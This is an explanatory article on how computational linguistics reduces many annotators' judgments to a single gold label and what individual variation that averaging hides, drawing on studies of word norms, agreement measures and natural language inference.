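# Single gold-standard evaluation in computational linguistics and the individual variation it averages away

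## What is a gold standard, and how is it made from many people's judgments?

Computational linguistics uses computers to study human language. Its practical branch, natural language processing, produces programs that translate text, answer questions about it, or decide whether a review is favourable. To find out how well such a program works, researchers usually compare its output with people's answers to the same questions. A gold standard is the reference for this comparison. It consists of one answer per item that counts as correct or, for some tests, one body of text. Many researchers call it the "ground truth".

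The people who supply the answers are called annotators. Some are trained linguists, and others are students or online workers who earn a few cents per answer. Projects often give the same item to several annotators, who do not always agree, so their answers have to be reduced to one. Any rule for doing this is a form of aggregation.

### One review, from guidelines to score

Suppose a team is building a test for sentiment classifiers, programs that label texts as positive, negative or neutral. One of the test texts is a restaurant review: "Forty minutes for a table. The dumplings almost make up for it." The team writes guidelines that define the three labels and explain how to label mixed cases. For instance, annotators might have to judge the writer's overall verdict and ignore any star rating.

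Annotation projects follow much the same steps. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) list them in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*: choosing the texts, defining the phenomenon, writing the labelling scheme and its guidelines, having several people annotate, measuring how far they agree, and aggregating their labels. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, explain that two or more annotators usually label a sample independently, and if they agree too rarely, the team rewrites the guidelines or redesigns the task and tries again. According to Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, designers aim for the scheme that produces the most agreement, then reconcile by hand or aggregate any remaining disagreement.

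Now five annotators read the dumpling review. Three answer "negative", one "neutral" and one "positive", and the team releases the label "negative". A classifier earns a point for outputting "negative" and nothing for "neutral" or "positive". Accuracy, the most common score, is the share of items on which the classifier's output matches the released label. The split among the annotators doesn't affect accuracy, and nobody outside the team can recover the split unless the team publishes the individual answers.

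Many items are never labeled by five annotators. In the procedure Passonneau and Carpenter describe, once annotators agree closely enough on a sample, a single annotator labels each item of the final dataset. Most of the gold labels then depend on one person's judgment and are justified by the agreement measured on the sample. Passonneau and Carpenter are surprised that researchers have paid so little attention to whether the sample resembles the rest of the data.

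### Votes, means, adjudicators and models

The simplest rule is the majority vote, in which the label that most annotators chose becomes the gold label. Ties need another rule, such as a random choice. For numbers, the usual rule is the mean. Snow, O’Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, had people rate news headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, fear, joy and other emotions, and averaged the ratings. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, treat the vote and the mean as versions of one practice, which they call "averaging". The term is fair, since both methods give every annotator equal weight and produce a single value.

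In adjudication, annotators label independently, and then a senior colleague decides the items on which they differ, or the annotators discuss those items until they agree. An adjudicator with the guidelines to hand can catch mistakes that would survive a vote. But the contested labels, where judgment mattered most, then depend on very few people. Carletta, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, was sceptical of giving anyone that authority. Carletta argued that for subjective codings "there are no real experts", and that what counts is how newcomers manage with the written instructions alone. Carletta also criticised a study that measured each annotator against the majority opinion, because it assumed the majority was always right and so in effect treated it as an expert.

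A vote also gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. The remedy came from medical statistics, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). The paper deals with errors in patient records, where several doctors may record different histories for the same patient and nobody has the true answer to check them against. In its model, each item has one true category, which is hidden. Each category has a prevalence, which is the share of all items that belong to it. Each annotator has a table of response rates, which gives the probability that they choose each possible answer when an item belongs to a given true category.

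If the prevalence of each category and each annotator's table of response rates were known, Bayes's rule would give the probability that each category is the true one. The rule multiplies a category's prevalence by the probability of every answer received, assuming that category is true, and then rescales the products so that they sum to one. Because the prevalences and tables are unknown, the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates them together with the labels. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority votes, and computes each annotator's response rates against them. It then uses those rates to recompute the probability of every label, and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing.

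Passonneau and Carpenter work through a small case in which this reasoning overturns a vote. There are two categories, A and B, with prevalences of 0.2 and 0.8. Annotators 1 and 2 answer A, and annotator 3 answers B. Annotator 1 gives the answer A for 75% of true A items, but also for 40% of true B items. For annotator 2 the figures are 65% and 30%. Annotator 3 is better, right on 90% of the A items and 80% of the B items. The two products are then

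A: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

B: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

and after rescaling, A has a probability of 0.11, although it won the vote two to one. Part of this is due to A being rare. But even if the two categories were equally common, A would reach only about 0.34, because the two people who chose it choose it too readily.

A project that has some items with trusted labels can skip the cycle and measure each annotator's accuracy directly. In the simplest version, which Snow and colleagues mention, each vote has a weight of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the annotator's accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, enough to outweigh five people who are right 60% of the time and get 0.4 each. Someone who is right half the time gets zero. Snow and colleagues used a fuller version, with separate response rates for each label, and it improved the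 accuracy of crowd labels over simple voting by 4.0% on one task and 3.4% on another.

These models make far better use of the answers than a vote does, but they also assume that each item has exactly one right answer. If an annotator consistently takes mixed reviews as favourable and most others take them as unfavourable, Dawid and Skene's tables can only show that annotator as having a high error rate, even if both readings are legitimate.

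### How much agreement is enough?

Before they aggregate, teams usually report inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which different annotators give the same judgment on the same items. A raw percentage is a poor measure of it, because people who answered at random would agree some of the time too, and how often depends on the number of labels and on how common each one is. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

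κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators might label 100 reviews as positive or negative, agreeing on 80 and each calling 70 positive. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "positive" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the reviews and "negative" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or 0.52, which means the pair achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

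Whether 0.52 is good enough is a matter of convention. Carletta passed on a rule of thumb from content analysis, the branch of social science that codes texts into categories. Under this rule, data are reliable above 0.8 and support tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8, so the two annotators above would fall short of both thresholds. The rule came with the warning that the acceptable level depends entirely on the purpose of the data. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that if 95% of items belong to one category, chance agreement is already 90.5%, so two annotators who agree on 90% of the items have done worse than chance.

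Krippendorff's alpha extends the correction for chance agreement to any number of annotators, even when some of them skipped items. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts for less than a 1 against a 5.

None of these coefficients measures whether the labels are right. Artstein and Poesio distinguish reliability, which is consistency between annotators, from validity, which is whether the labels capture the phenomenon. They regard reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient, because annotators can share a bias. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two annotators who always give the wrong answer on a two-label task agree perfectly. They also doubt that validity requires agreement. In their study, they asked crowd workers which dictionary sense each of 45 words had in a given sentence, and collected up to 25 answers per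 occurrence. Their model assumes that each occurrence has one correct sense, and under that assumption it assigned confident labels to most occurrences, including those of words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly.

### The assumption underneath

What justifies averaging in the first place is an old idea from the theory of measurement. Write the rating that annotator *j* gives to item *i* as

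x(i, j) = t(i) + e(i, j)

where t(i) is the item's true value and e(i, j) is that annotator's error. Suppose the errors are independent of one another, average out to zero, and have a standard deviation of σ. Then the mean of *n* ratings misses the true value by a typical amount of σ/√*n*. If single ratings on a ten-point scale scatter with a standard deviation of 2, the mean of four ratings has a standard error of 1, and the mean of sixteen has one of 0.5. Halving the error takes four times as many annotators.

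The same logic applies to majority votes. If three independent annotators are each right 80% of the time on a two-label task, the majority label is correct 89.6% of the time. With five annotators, it is correct 94% of the time.

Both halves of the assumption can fail. Errors are not independent when the item itself is misleading. Passonneau and Carpenter report that annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names in a corpus that one of the two helped to collect, and adding more people does not reduce an error that everyone shares. The assumption that there is a single t(i) for everybody is harder to check, because the mean can be calculated just as well if it is false. If one person's considered rating of an item is 3 and another's is 7, the mean of a large group will still settle down to a very precise number, but that number describes the group, and the scatter around it is no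 longer error.

### Why one answer won

For a long time, researchers on discourse (the structure of conversations and longer texts) gave examples with their own interpretations and let readers decide whether these sounded plausible, rather than collecting judgments from several people. By the mid-1990s they had begun to ask for evidence that other people could make the same judgments. Carletta examined four studies that gave such evidence and found that they used four unrelated measures of reliability. She proposed kappa mainly because it would make results comparable, and the field adopted it quickly. Artstein and Poesio describe her proposal as enormously influential.

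Comparability also explains the appeal of the single gold label. Once every item has one fixed answer, a program can quickly score and rank any number of systems. Shared tasks depend on this, since the organisers release one test set and score every team's system against the same labels. Even Basile and colleagues, who want the practice changed, grant that it made automatic evaluation possible and sped up model development.

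Labels later became cheap to collect. Snow and colleagues used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can take on small paid tasks, to collect ten answers per item on five language tasks that already had expert labels. They bought 21,690 labels for $25.82. Ten workers rated the similarity of 30 word pairs in under eleven minutes, and their mean ratings correlated at 0.952 with the published averages, close to the 0.958 that an earlier study found with ten subjects. In the emotion-rating task, four non-experts were needed on average to match one expert, though even ten fell slightly short on fear.

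The best case for aggregation in that study is an item where the vote exposed an error in the expert label. Workers chose the sense of the word "president" in 177 passages, and their majority differed from the expert label only once, by nine votes to one. The sentence was about the Egyptian president's plan to visit Libya, but the expert label identified him as the head of a company. This was a mistake rather than a difference of perspective. All annotators make mistakes, including experts, and a vote is a good way to find some of them.

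The emotion ratings are harder to interpret. The six experts agreed only moderately. On anger, an expert's ratings correlated at 0.46 on average with the mean of the other five. Snow and colleagues then judged the crowd by its correlation with averages of the experts' ratings. The crowd's average approaches the experts' average as workers are added. This would happen if each person's departure from the mean were noise, but also if people differ in how much anger they find in a headline, and the design cannot distinguish the two.

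Three forms of gold standard matter most here. Mean similarity ratings are averages of the scores people gave when asked how similar two words are in meaning, from near-synonyms such as "boy" and "lad" to unrelated pairs such as "noon" and "string". Sentiment labels classify a text as positive, negative or neutral based on annotators' combined judgments. A held-out corpus is text that developers keep out of a model's training so that they can measure how well the model predicts that text, using a score called perplexity.

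### The challenge to the single answer

By the early 2020s, a number of researchers had come to think that the single answer was the wrong target for much of this work. Basile and colleagues give three reasons why annotators differ. People vary in background and in ways that age, gender and education do not capture. Texts are often ambiguous, sometimes on purpose, as in jokes and political speech. Circumstances also change, so the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. They cite persistent disagreement even over parts of speech and coreference (which expressions in a text refer to the same thing), where it is less expected than in judgments of hate speech or sentiment. They note that people who evaluate machine translation had long accepted several correct outputs for one input, and ask why tasks of interpretation should be any different.

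They also argue against testing models only on the items that annotators agree about, because that would raise the scores while hiding what the task is really like. Most of the evidence in their position paper comes from earlier studies, which provide stronger evidence that disagreement is common than of how much of it is legitimate.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses the term "human label variation" for plausible variation between annotators, as opposed to error, which comes from such things as lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. On this account, a single truth makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether "learn" is a verb or whether a picture contains a bird, though Fleisig and colleagues cite an image-labelling study in which annotators differed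 even over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. A single truth makes much less sense for whether a comment is toxic, or for what someone means by replying "I'm just mad at my agent" when asked if everything is all right. The definition distinguishes variation from error but does not explain how to tell them apart in a set of labels, which Plank lists among the problems that research had largely overlooked.

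Fleisig and colleagues describe a paradigm shift in how researchers treat disagreement between annotators. Researchers have long collected several labels to recover one underlying truth, and attributed disagreement to confusing tasks or poor annotators. In the newer paradigm, which Fleisig and colleagues call perspectivist, researchers treat the differences between annotators as information worth keeping. This change has gone further in data collection and model training than in testing. Fleisig and colleagues observe that most perspectivist papers still evaluate against majority labels. They attribute this to models typically producing a single answer, which the field has had few ways to judge except by comparing it with the aggregated label.

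## What does an average or a majority vote leave out?

A perfect score against an aggregated label means that a model matches the label, and how well it then matches any one person depends on what the aggregation threw away. Working that out takes a fuller version of the measurement equation, with the old error term split up:

x(i, j) = m + a(i) + b(j) + c(i, j) + e(i, j)

Here m is the mean of all the ratings, and a(i) is the item effect, the amount by which people in general rate item *i* above or below that mean. The term b(j) is annotator *j*'s scale habit, a tendency to give high or low numbers to everything. The annotator-by-item difference, c(i, j), is how far annotator *j*'s view of item *i* departs from what m, a(i) and b(j) together predict. Only e(i, j) is now error, such as a misread word or a slip of the finger.

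Suppose three people rate three words from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant), and nobody makes a slip:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sushi | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| gym | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| holiday | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Cleo's ratings differ from the means only by scale habit, since she rates every word exactly one point lower. Ana tends to rate a point high, so her habit predicts a 6 for "sushi", but she gives it an 8. Ben has no scale habit, yet he gives it a 3, two points below the mean. For "gym", Ana rates lower than her habit predicts and Ben rates higher. Sushi has a slightly higher mean pleasantness rating than the gym, but Ben rates the gym three points higher than sushi.

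Averaging over the annotators gives

mean(i) = m + a(i) + (average b) + (average c for item *i*) + (average e for item *i*)

The c terms are departures from the general view, so they cancel in the average. For "sushi" they are +2, −2 and 0. Errors also cancel if they are independent. The average then contains only the overall mean, the item effect and the average scale habit. Individual differences disappear more completely as a team hires more annotators.

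Losing the scale habits, b, often does no harm. Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022), in *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, explain that two people rating faces may give different numbers but rank the faces identically, which is a difference in b, or may have opposite preferences, which is a difference in c. A researcher can remove most of b by subtracting each person's own mean. But b is not always just a habit. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, call it ambiguous, because someone who rates every voice as attractive may tend to use the top of the scale or may really find voices attractive. Differences in b also matter more when the answers are labels, because an annotator who is slightly quicker than the others to call a review negative will repeatedly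 disagree with them on borderline reviews.

The c term contains individual meaning. If "sushi" is a treat to Ana and repellent to Ben, that difference appears only in c.

### Taste or slip?

In a real dataset, Ana might have pressed the wrong key. The row and column means estimate m, a(i) and b(j). Subtracting those estimates from her 8 leaves +2, which is the sum of c and e, and the sum alone can't determine either one. Adding annotators or items doesn't help, because each new rating has its own c and e.

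In *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, a study of ratings that students received in clinics, each student had a different set of raters, so the analysis could not separate a rater's general severity from that rater's view of a particular student. A crowdsourced dataset has the same problem if every item has its own set of annotators.

Asking the same person to rate the same item again makes it possible to separate c from e. The two ratings share m, a, b and c, so the difference between them contains only error, and its variance is twice the error variance. Suppose the remainders, c plus e, have a variance of 2.0 across a dataset, and the differences between first and second ratings have a variance of 1.6. Then the error variance is 0.8, and the variance of c is the remaining 1.2.

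For this reason, Lavan and Sutherland had every participant rate each of 84 voices or faces twice in one short session. Albohn and colleagues describe an earlier study by Hönekopp in which people rated the attractiveness of faces twice, a week apart. The length of the gap matters because people who remember their first answer may repeat a mistake, which then looks like taste. Over a long gap, a real change of mind can look like error. Most datasets of word ratings and text labels have no second answer from the same person.

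### Averages that few people chose

Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, gives an example of a misleading mean. If half the annotators rate a word 1 on a five-point scale and half rate it 5, the mean is 3, the same as if everyone had rated it 3. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from their mean, is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

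Pollock looked for such words in a set of norms, which are published tables of average ratings that other researchers reuse. Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman had asked more than 4,000 people to rate some 40,000 English words from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). About 25 people rated each word. Raters largely agreed about the most concrete words and somewhat less about the most abstract ones, but they hardly ever agreed about words in the middle. Among 14,592 nouns, only a handful had a mean near 3 and a standard deviation below 1.

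One reason is that a rating of 3 has no clear meaning. The instructions defined concrete words as those whose meaning people experience through the senses, which doesn't explain what a half-concrete word would be. Another is that annotators saw the words without context. Half of them may take "deed" as a legal document and the other half as a brave act, in which case the mean rating describes neither sense.

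In experiments that compare memory for abstract and concrete words, many of the "abstract" words were really words that people disagreed about. Pollock found only 275 clearly abstract nouns, which every annotator knew and whose concreteness ratings had a mean of 2 or less and a standard deviation of at most 1, compared with 2,888 equally clear concrete nouns. Emotional ratings have a similar problem. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), "sushi" averages 6.25 and "gym" 5.84, so both look fairly neutral, but their standard deviations are above 2.5. Pollock considers this spread easier to interpret, since it makes sense that people attach different feelings to a word.

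Pollock also ran three memory experiments with better-chosen words. The first two found no advantage for concrete words. The third also matched the words for emotional strength, and people recalled 68% of the concrete words and 62% of the abstract ones. None of the three found a significant difference between concrete words and disputed mid-scale words. But each used few words per condition, so they don't settle whether disagreement about a word is related to how well people remember it.

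How divided are mid-scale words in practice? Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings*, took the 500 nouns whose mean concreteness was closest to 3 and went back to the individual ratings. They represented each noun by the share of annotators who chose each number, and had a clustering algorithm sort the nouns into three groups with similar shares. Here is one word from each group, with means and standard deviations worked out from the shares:

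| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| definition | 32% | 11% | 14% | 11% | 32% | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| discussion | 15% | 7% | 48% | 15% | 15% | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| booster | 32% | 7% | 14% | 29% | 18% | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The groups have almost the same mean ratings but different patterns of ratings. The researchers chose to have three groups, and the algorithm would have returned four if they had asked for four. Even in the most divided group, only about 52% of ratings were 1s or 5s on average, which is far from Pollock's half-and-half example. The middle of the scale is also meaningful. A classifier that used information such as how strongly people see or touch the thing named could distinguish mid-scale nouns from very concrete ones 93% of the time and from very abstract ones 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Knupleš and colleagues conclude that many of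 these words are genuinely intermediate, and that annotators also disagree about them in several different ways.

A more basic objection to inferring two camps from such numbers is that ratings are ordinal, as Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*. A 4 is more than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. In their model, each annotator's impression is a point on a continuous line, and four thresholds divide the line into the five possible answers. If the thresholds are close together in the middle, most impressions become 1s or 5s.

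The effect can be large. If people's impressions of a word follow a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the thresholds are at −0.5, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the five answers receive 31%, 11%, 16%, 11% and 31% of the ratings. This is close to the pattern for "definition", even though the population has no camps and moderate impressions are the most common. Taylor and colleagues reproduced Pollock's overall pattern of means and standard deviations in the same way in their simulations. They also cite a reply to Pollock by Neath and Surprenant, who found that concreteness had the same effect on recall whether or not people agreed about the words.

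These are good reasons to trust the mean as a measure of where a word stands for people in general, but they don't show that individuals agree. The impressions in the example still spread along the line, and the simulations produced that spread from scale habits and random error, with no c term. Real annotators' impressions could spread for the same reasons, or because the word means different things to them.

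### The same two dissenters

A majority vote can leave out some annotators' judgments entirely. Suppose five annotators, A to E, label 100 reviews as positive or negative, and D and E are outvoted three to two every time. A model that outputs the majority label for all 100 reviews has an accuracy of 100%, even though its labels never match D's or E's.

Now suppose the dissent rotates, so that each of the ten possible pairs is outvoted on ten reviews. Each annotator belongs to four of the ten pairs and so dissents on 40 reviews, and the same perfect model agrees with each annotator 60% of the time. The gold labels, the model's score and the vote counts are all unchanged, so publishing "three to two" beside every label would not show which situation had occurred. Krippendorff's alpha would also be the same, because it depends only on how many people gave each answer to each item. A researcher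 needs to know who gave which answer to tell a permanent minority from a shifting one.

Real annotators are rarely as consistent as D and E, and someone who dissented on every review may have mixed up the two buttons. More plausibly, two annotators who read irony differently from the rest would be outvoted on most ironic reviews. The model's accuracy would again be the same as if the dissent had been spread randomly.

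### Stable averages of people who disagree

Raters can disagree widely about idioms, although the very high reliability figures often reported for norms can suggest that individual differences are small. In *Normative data for idiomatic expressions* (Nordmann and Jambazova, 2016), 160 Bulgarian speakers rated 90 Bulgarian idioms, and 36 English speakers rated word-for-word translations such as "I step on the lion's tail". Each person judged how familiar the idiom was, how well they knew its meaning, whether it could be meant literally, and how much its words contributed to the figurative meaning. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.12 and 0.39 on every measure, far below the usual threshold of 0.67.

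Some of the low agreement arises because the items barely differ, not because the raters disagree. The English speakers found nearly all the translations unfamiliar, which lowers alpha for the same reason that kappa is low when one label dominates. Lack of variation can't explain the alpha of 0.12 for the Bulgarians' ratings of how much the words contributed to the meaning, because those ratings used the whole seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.1.

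The larger Bulgarian group did not agree better than the English one overall. Nor should anyone expect it to, because alpha estimates how well individuals agree, and adding people does not make any two of them more alike. What does improve is the reliability of the mean. If a single rating has reliability r, the mean of *n* ratings has reliability

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The Bulgarians agreed very poorly in their familiarity ratings, with an alpha of 0.19. Yet if we treat that alpha as r, the mean of 160 ratings has a reliability of about 0.97, which is nearly perfect.

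The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the reliability of one person's rating from that of an average. *CzeLex* (Brand, Smolík and colleagues, 2026) reports norms for 9,601 Czech words, with reliabilities from 0.93 to 0.98. The lowest is for imageability, how easily a word brings an image to mind, where a typical word had 33 ratings. That implies a reliability of only about 0.29 for one person's rating. The norms are excellent as averages but would be a poor guide to a particular Czech speaker's answers.

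If people differ this much, something about them might predict how. In *Grasping Variance in Word Norms*, Muraki, Born and Pexman (2025) tested whether motor imagery, the ability to imagine movements, does so. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They asked 130 people how easily one hand could grasp the things that 350 words refer to. The participants then took two tests of motor imagery. In one, they pictured a series of hand movements and chose the picture that showed the final position. They also rated how vivid their imagery was.

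Most of the results were null. No imagery measure significantly predicted whether a person rated words higher or lower than average. The researchers had also expected people who did better on the imagery tests to give more extreme ratings, further from the mean in either direction, but the tests did not predict this either. Self-rated vividness, included mainly as a control, did predict more extreme ratings (p < .01), but the effect was tiny. People one standard deviation higher in vividness gave ratings about 0.05 of a point further from the mean, and all the measures together explained 0.6% of the variance in extremeness. Muraki and colleagues checked whether the link arose because some people favor the ends of any scale, including the one used to rate vividness, and found that this explained some of it but not all.

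About 61% of the variance in the ratings went with the word and only 6% with the person, but this doesn't show that individual differences hardly matter. The 6% measures b, the general tendency to rate high or low. The test for higher or lower ratings was also a test of b, because it looked for people who find everything more graspable. Roughly a third of the variance belongs to neither the word nor the person. This third would include c if, for example, one person thinks of a "ball" as a tennis ball and another as a beach ball. Each participant rated each word only once, so c can't be separated from error.

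### What better norms would contain

Pollock advises experimenters to choose words with low standard deviations. de Zubicaray, Arciuli and colleagues (2023), in *Non-arbitrary mappings between size and sound of English words*, followed this advice when they studied whether words for big things sound different from words for small ones. They excluded the 27% of words whose standard deviation in the size norms was above 1.5. This is sensible for a study of patterns that English speakers share, but as a general policy for norms or test sets it would remove the words on which people differ.

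Taylor and colleagues would keep all the words and change the calculation. Their cumulative link mixed model estimates the thresholds, each word's position on the underlying line and how each annotator tends to use the scale, all together. An extended version also estimates how widely impressions of each word vary, without distortion from the ends of the scale. This would help distinguish words like "bridegroom" and "name". Both average close to neutral on a scale from masculine to feminine, but "bridegroom" does so because people disagree about it, while most people agree that "name" is neutral.

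The model's advantage over plain means depends on how the norms are used. Taylor and colleagues accept that means are good enough for ordering words, but recommend their model when the distances between words matter. Brand and colleagues calculated both means and model estimates for their Czech words, and found that the two worked equally well for predicting how quickly and accurately people recognised words. The model still gives each word one position on the line for everybody. The standard version estimates no c term, so it treats whatever is particular to one person and one word as noise.

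The simplest remedy is to publish the individual ratings. Knupleš and colleagues could find their patterns only because they had them. Publishing the share of annotators who chose each answer would have been enough for that study, but identifying annotators who are always in the minority requires an anonymous code for each annotator. Brand and colleagues released every rating by all 4,405 of their participants, alongside the means and the model's estimates, so anyone can look up how one participant's view of a word differs from the average. But nobody rated the same word twice on the same scale, so readers still cannot tell whether a participant would give the same answer again.

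## Is disagreement error, a group difference or an individual one?

When Ben rates "sushi" two points below the mean, he may have pressed the wrong key, he may belong to a group of people who tend to dislike sushi, or the dislike may be particular to him. If he pressed the wrong key, he would probably give a different rating if asked again, or withdraw his rating of 3 if he saw it. If he is typical of a group, its other members will also rate sushi low, and knowing his group will help predict his rating. If the dislike is particular to him, he will repeat the low rating, and his group will be a poor guide to how he rates sushi.

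Error, group differences and individual differences can all contribute to the disagreement in one dataset, so the question is how much each accounts for. Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, also called textual entailment, in which annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the hypothesis is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). If the premise is that a woman is standing on a beach, "she is outside" is an entailment, "she is in her living room" is a contradiction, and "she has brown hair" is neutral. The task resembles logic more than taste, so legitimate differences between people should be harder to find in it than in more subjective tasks.

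### The same person, two weeks later

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported intra-annotator agreement, which measures how consistently annotators judge the same item when they see it again. More than half of those papers were about machine translation. Many papers in the archive have no annotators, but 56 is still very few for a field that routinely reports inter-annotator agreement.

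They then ran the missing experiment on a small scale, using 50 items from each of four datasets. The datasets covered offensive language, sentiment, natural language inference and anaphora (here, whether an expression refers to something). Sixteen American crowd workers labeled all 200 items twice, two weeks apart. On average, they gave the same label both times for 74.2% of the items. Even the most consistent annotator repeated only 81.5% of their labels, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%.

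Two different annotators disagreed on 33.3% of items, and a single annotator who answered again two weeks later disagreed with their own first answer on 25.8%. If every answer were a fresh draw from the range of answers that an item attracts, people would disagree with themselves as often as with each other. If everyone had a fixed view and never slipped, they would never disagree with themselves. The observed rate of self-disagreement is 77% of the rate between annotators. On these figures, about three quarters of the disagreement is of a kind that a single person also shows over two weeks, and about a quarter comes from stable differences between people.

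The same calculation for each task gives an unstable share of 85% for sentiment, a little over 80% for offensive language and anaphora, and 66% for natural language inference. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected the social tasks to show more stable personal views than the linguistic ones, but their data did not support this.

These shares are rough, as only 16 people took part. The researchers also chose items that had already divided annotators, so the rates do not apply to ordinary items. Some participants may have remembered their first answers, and earlier studies found that consistency falls as the gap between the two rounds grows.

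A more serious difficulty is that an unstable answer may not be a mistake. Someone who sees two good readings of a sentence may choose one in March and the other in April. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to sort items by whether annotators agreed with each other and whether each gave the same answer again later. If annotators repeat their own answers but disagree with each other, the item is subjective. If they neither repeat their answers reliably nor agree with each other, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators were careless. By this rule, 14.5% of the items were subjective and 36.5% fell into the ambiguous class.

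To check the rule, two researchers read the items and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Agreement between them was low, with a kappa of 0.47 for natural language inference, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. Even after they settled their differences with a third researcher, the classes had no significant relation to the agreement scores. Repeating a task therefore measures how stable people's answers are, but it does not show why an answer changed.

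### Labels that annotators take back

Another approach is to show people their old answers and ask whether they still make sense. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave 500 premise-hypothesis pairs to three master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. These four annotators chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a sentence to explain each choice. At least a month later, they read all 1,933 explained labels without names, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if every annotator who had given it rejected their own explanation.

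In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives only the lower end of the price range, and everyone later accepted their explanations. A third chose entailment, which was plainly a mistake, and all four annotators later rejected it. The fourth chose contradiction, because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, and later withdrew it, but two of the other three thought the explanation made sense. Whether the contradiction label counts as an error therefore depends on whether it is judged by its author or by the majority of the other annotators.

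Annotators stood by 88.6% of their explanations. The 500 items had 878 labels at first, counting each different label once per item, and 749 after the annotators withdrew their own errors, a loss of 15%. Such errors occurred in 37.6% of the items. Removing them raised inter-annotator agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50. Instead keeping only the labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted left 642 labels and raised agreement to 0.69.

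The peers' test was bound to raise agreement somewhat, because requiring the approval of others removes unusual readings along with mistakes. Of the 153 neutral explanations that failed either test, 92 failed only the peers' test. In the self-check, annotators read everyone's explanations before reconsidering, so some may have changed their minds because a colleague had a better argument. The 15% would then overestimate slips. It could also underestimate them, because people may defend a careless answer once they recognise it as theirs.

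Even after the self-check, the 500 items had an average of 1.5 labels each. Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew them from a collection of items with low agreement, so the average is not typical. But it shows that careful people can disagree about an inference and stand by their answers.

### Fifty annotators, then a hundred

If disagreement is noise around one true answer, many ratings should form a single cluster around that answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets. They asked 50 crowd workers per pair to rate on a slider how likely the hypothesis was, from −50 (definitely not true) to 50 (definitely true). Removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable ratings left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each worker's ratings to a common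 mean and spread, which removes most of the differences in how workers used the slider.

For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, and the other was a mixture that could combine several bell curves or settle on one. They then compared how probable each model made the ten unseen ratings. Suppose the rescaled ratings form two equal clusters around −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The mixture gives a new rating of +1 a probability density of 0.66, while the single curve gives it 0.24 because it has to stretch across both clusters. If the ratings really came from one bell curve, the extra curves would only capture chance patterns in the ratings used for fitting, and the mixture would predict new ratings no better than the single curve.

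For most pairs, the two models did equally well, so a single curve was enough. Where they differed, the mixture nearly always predicted better. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski conclude that human judgments for many pairs have more than one reproducible peak. The disagreement persisted when they collected more ratings and when they showed annotators more or less context.

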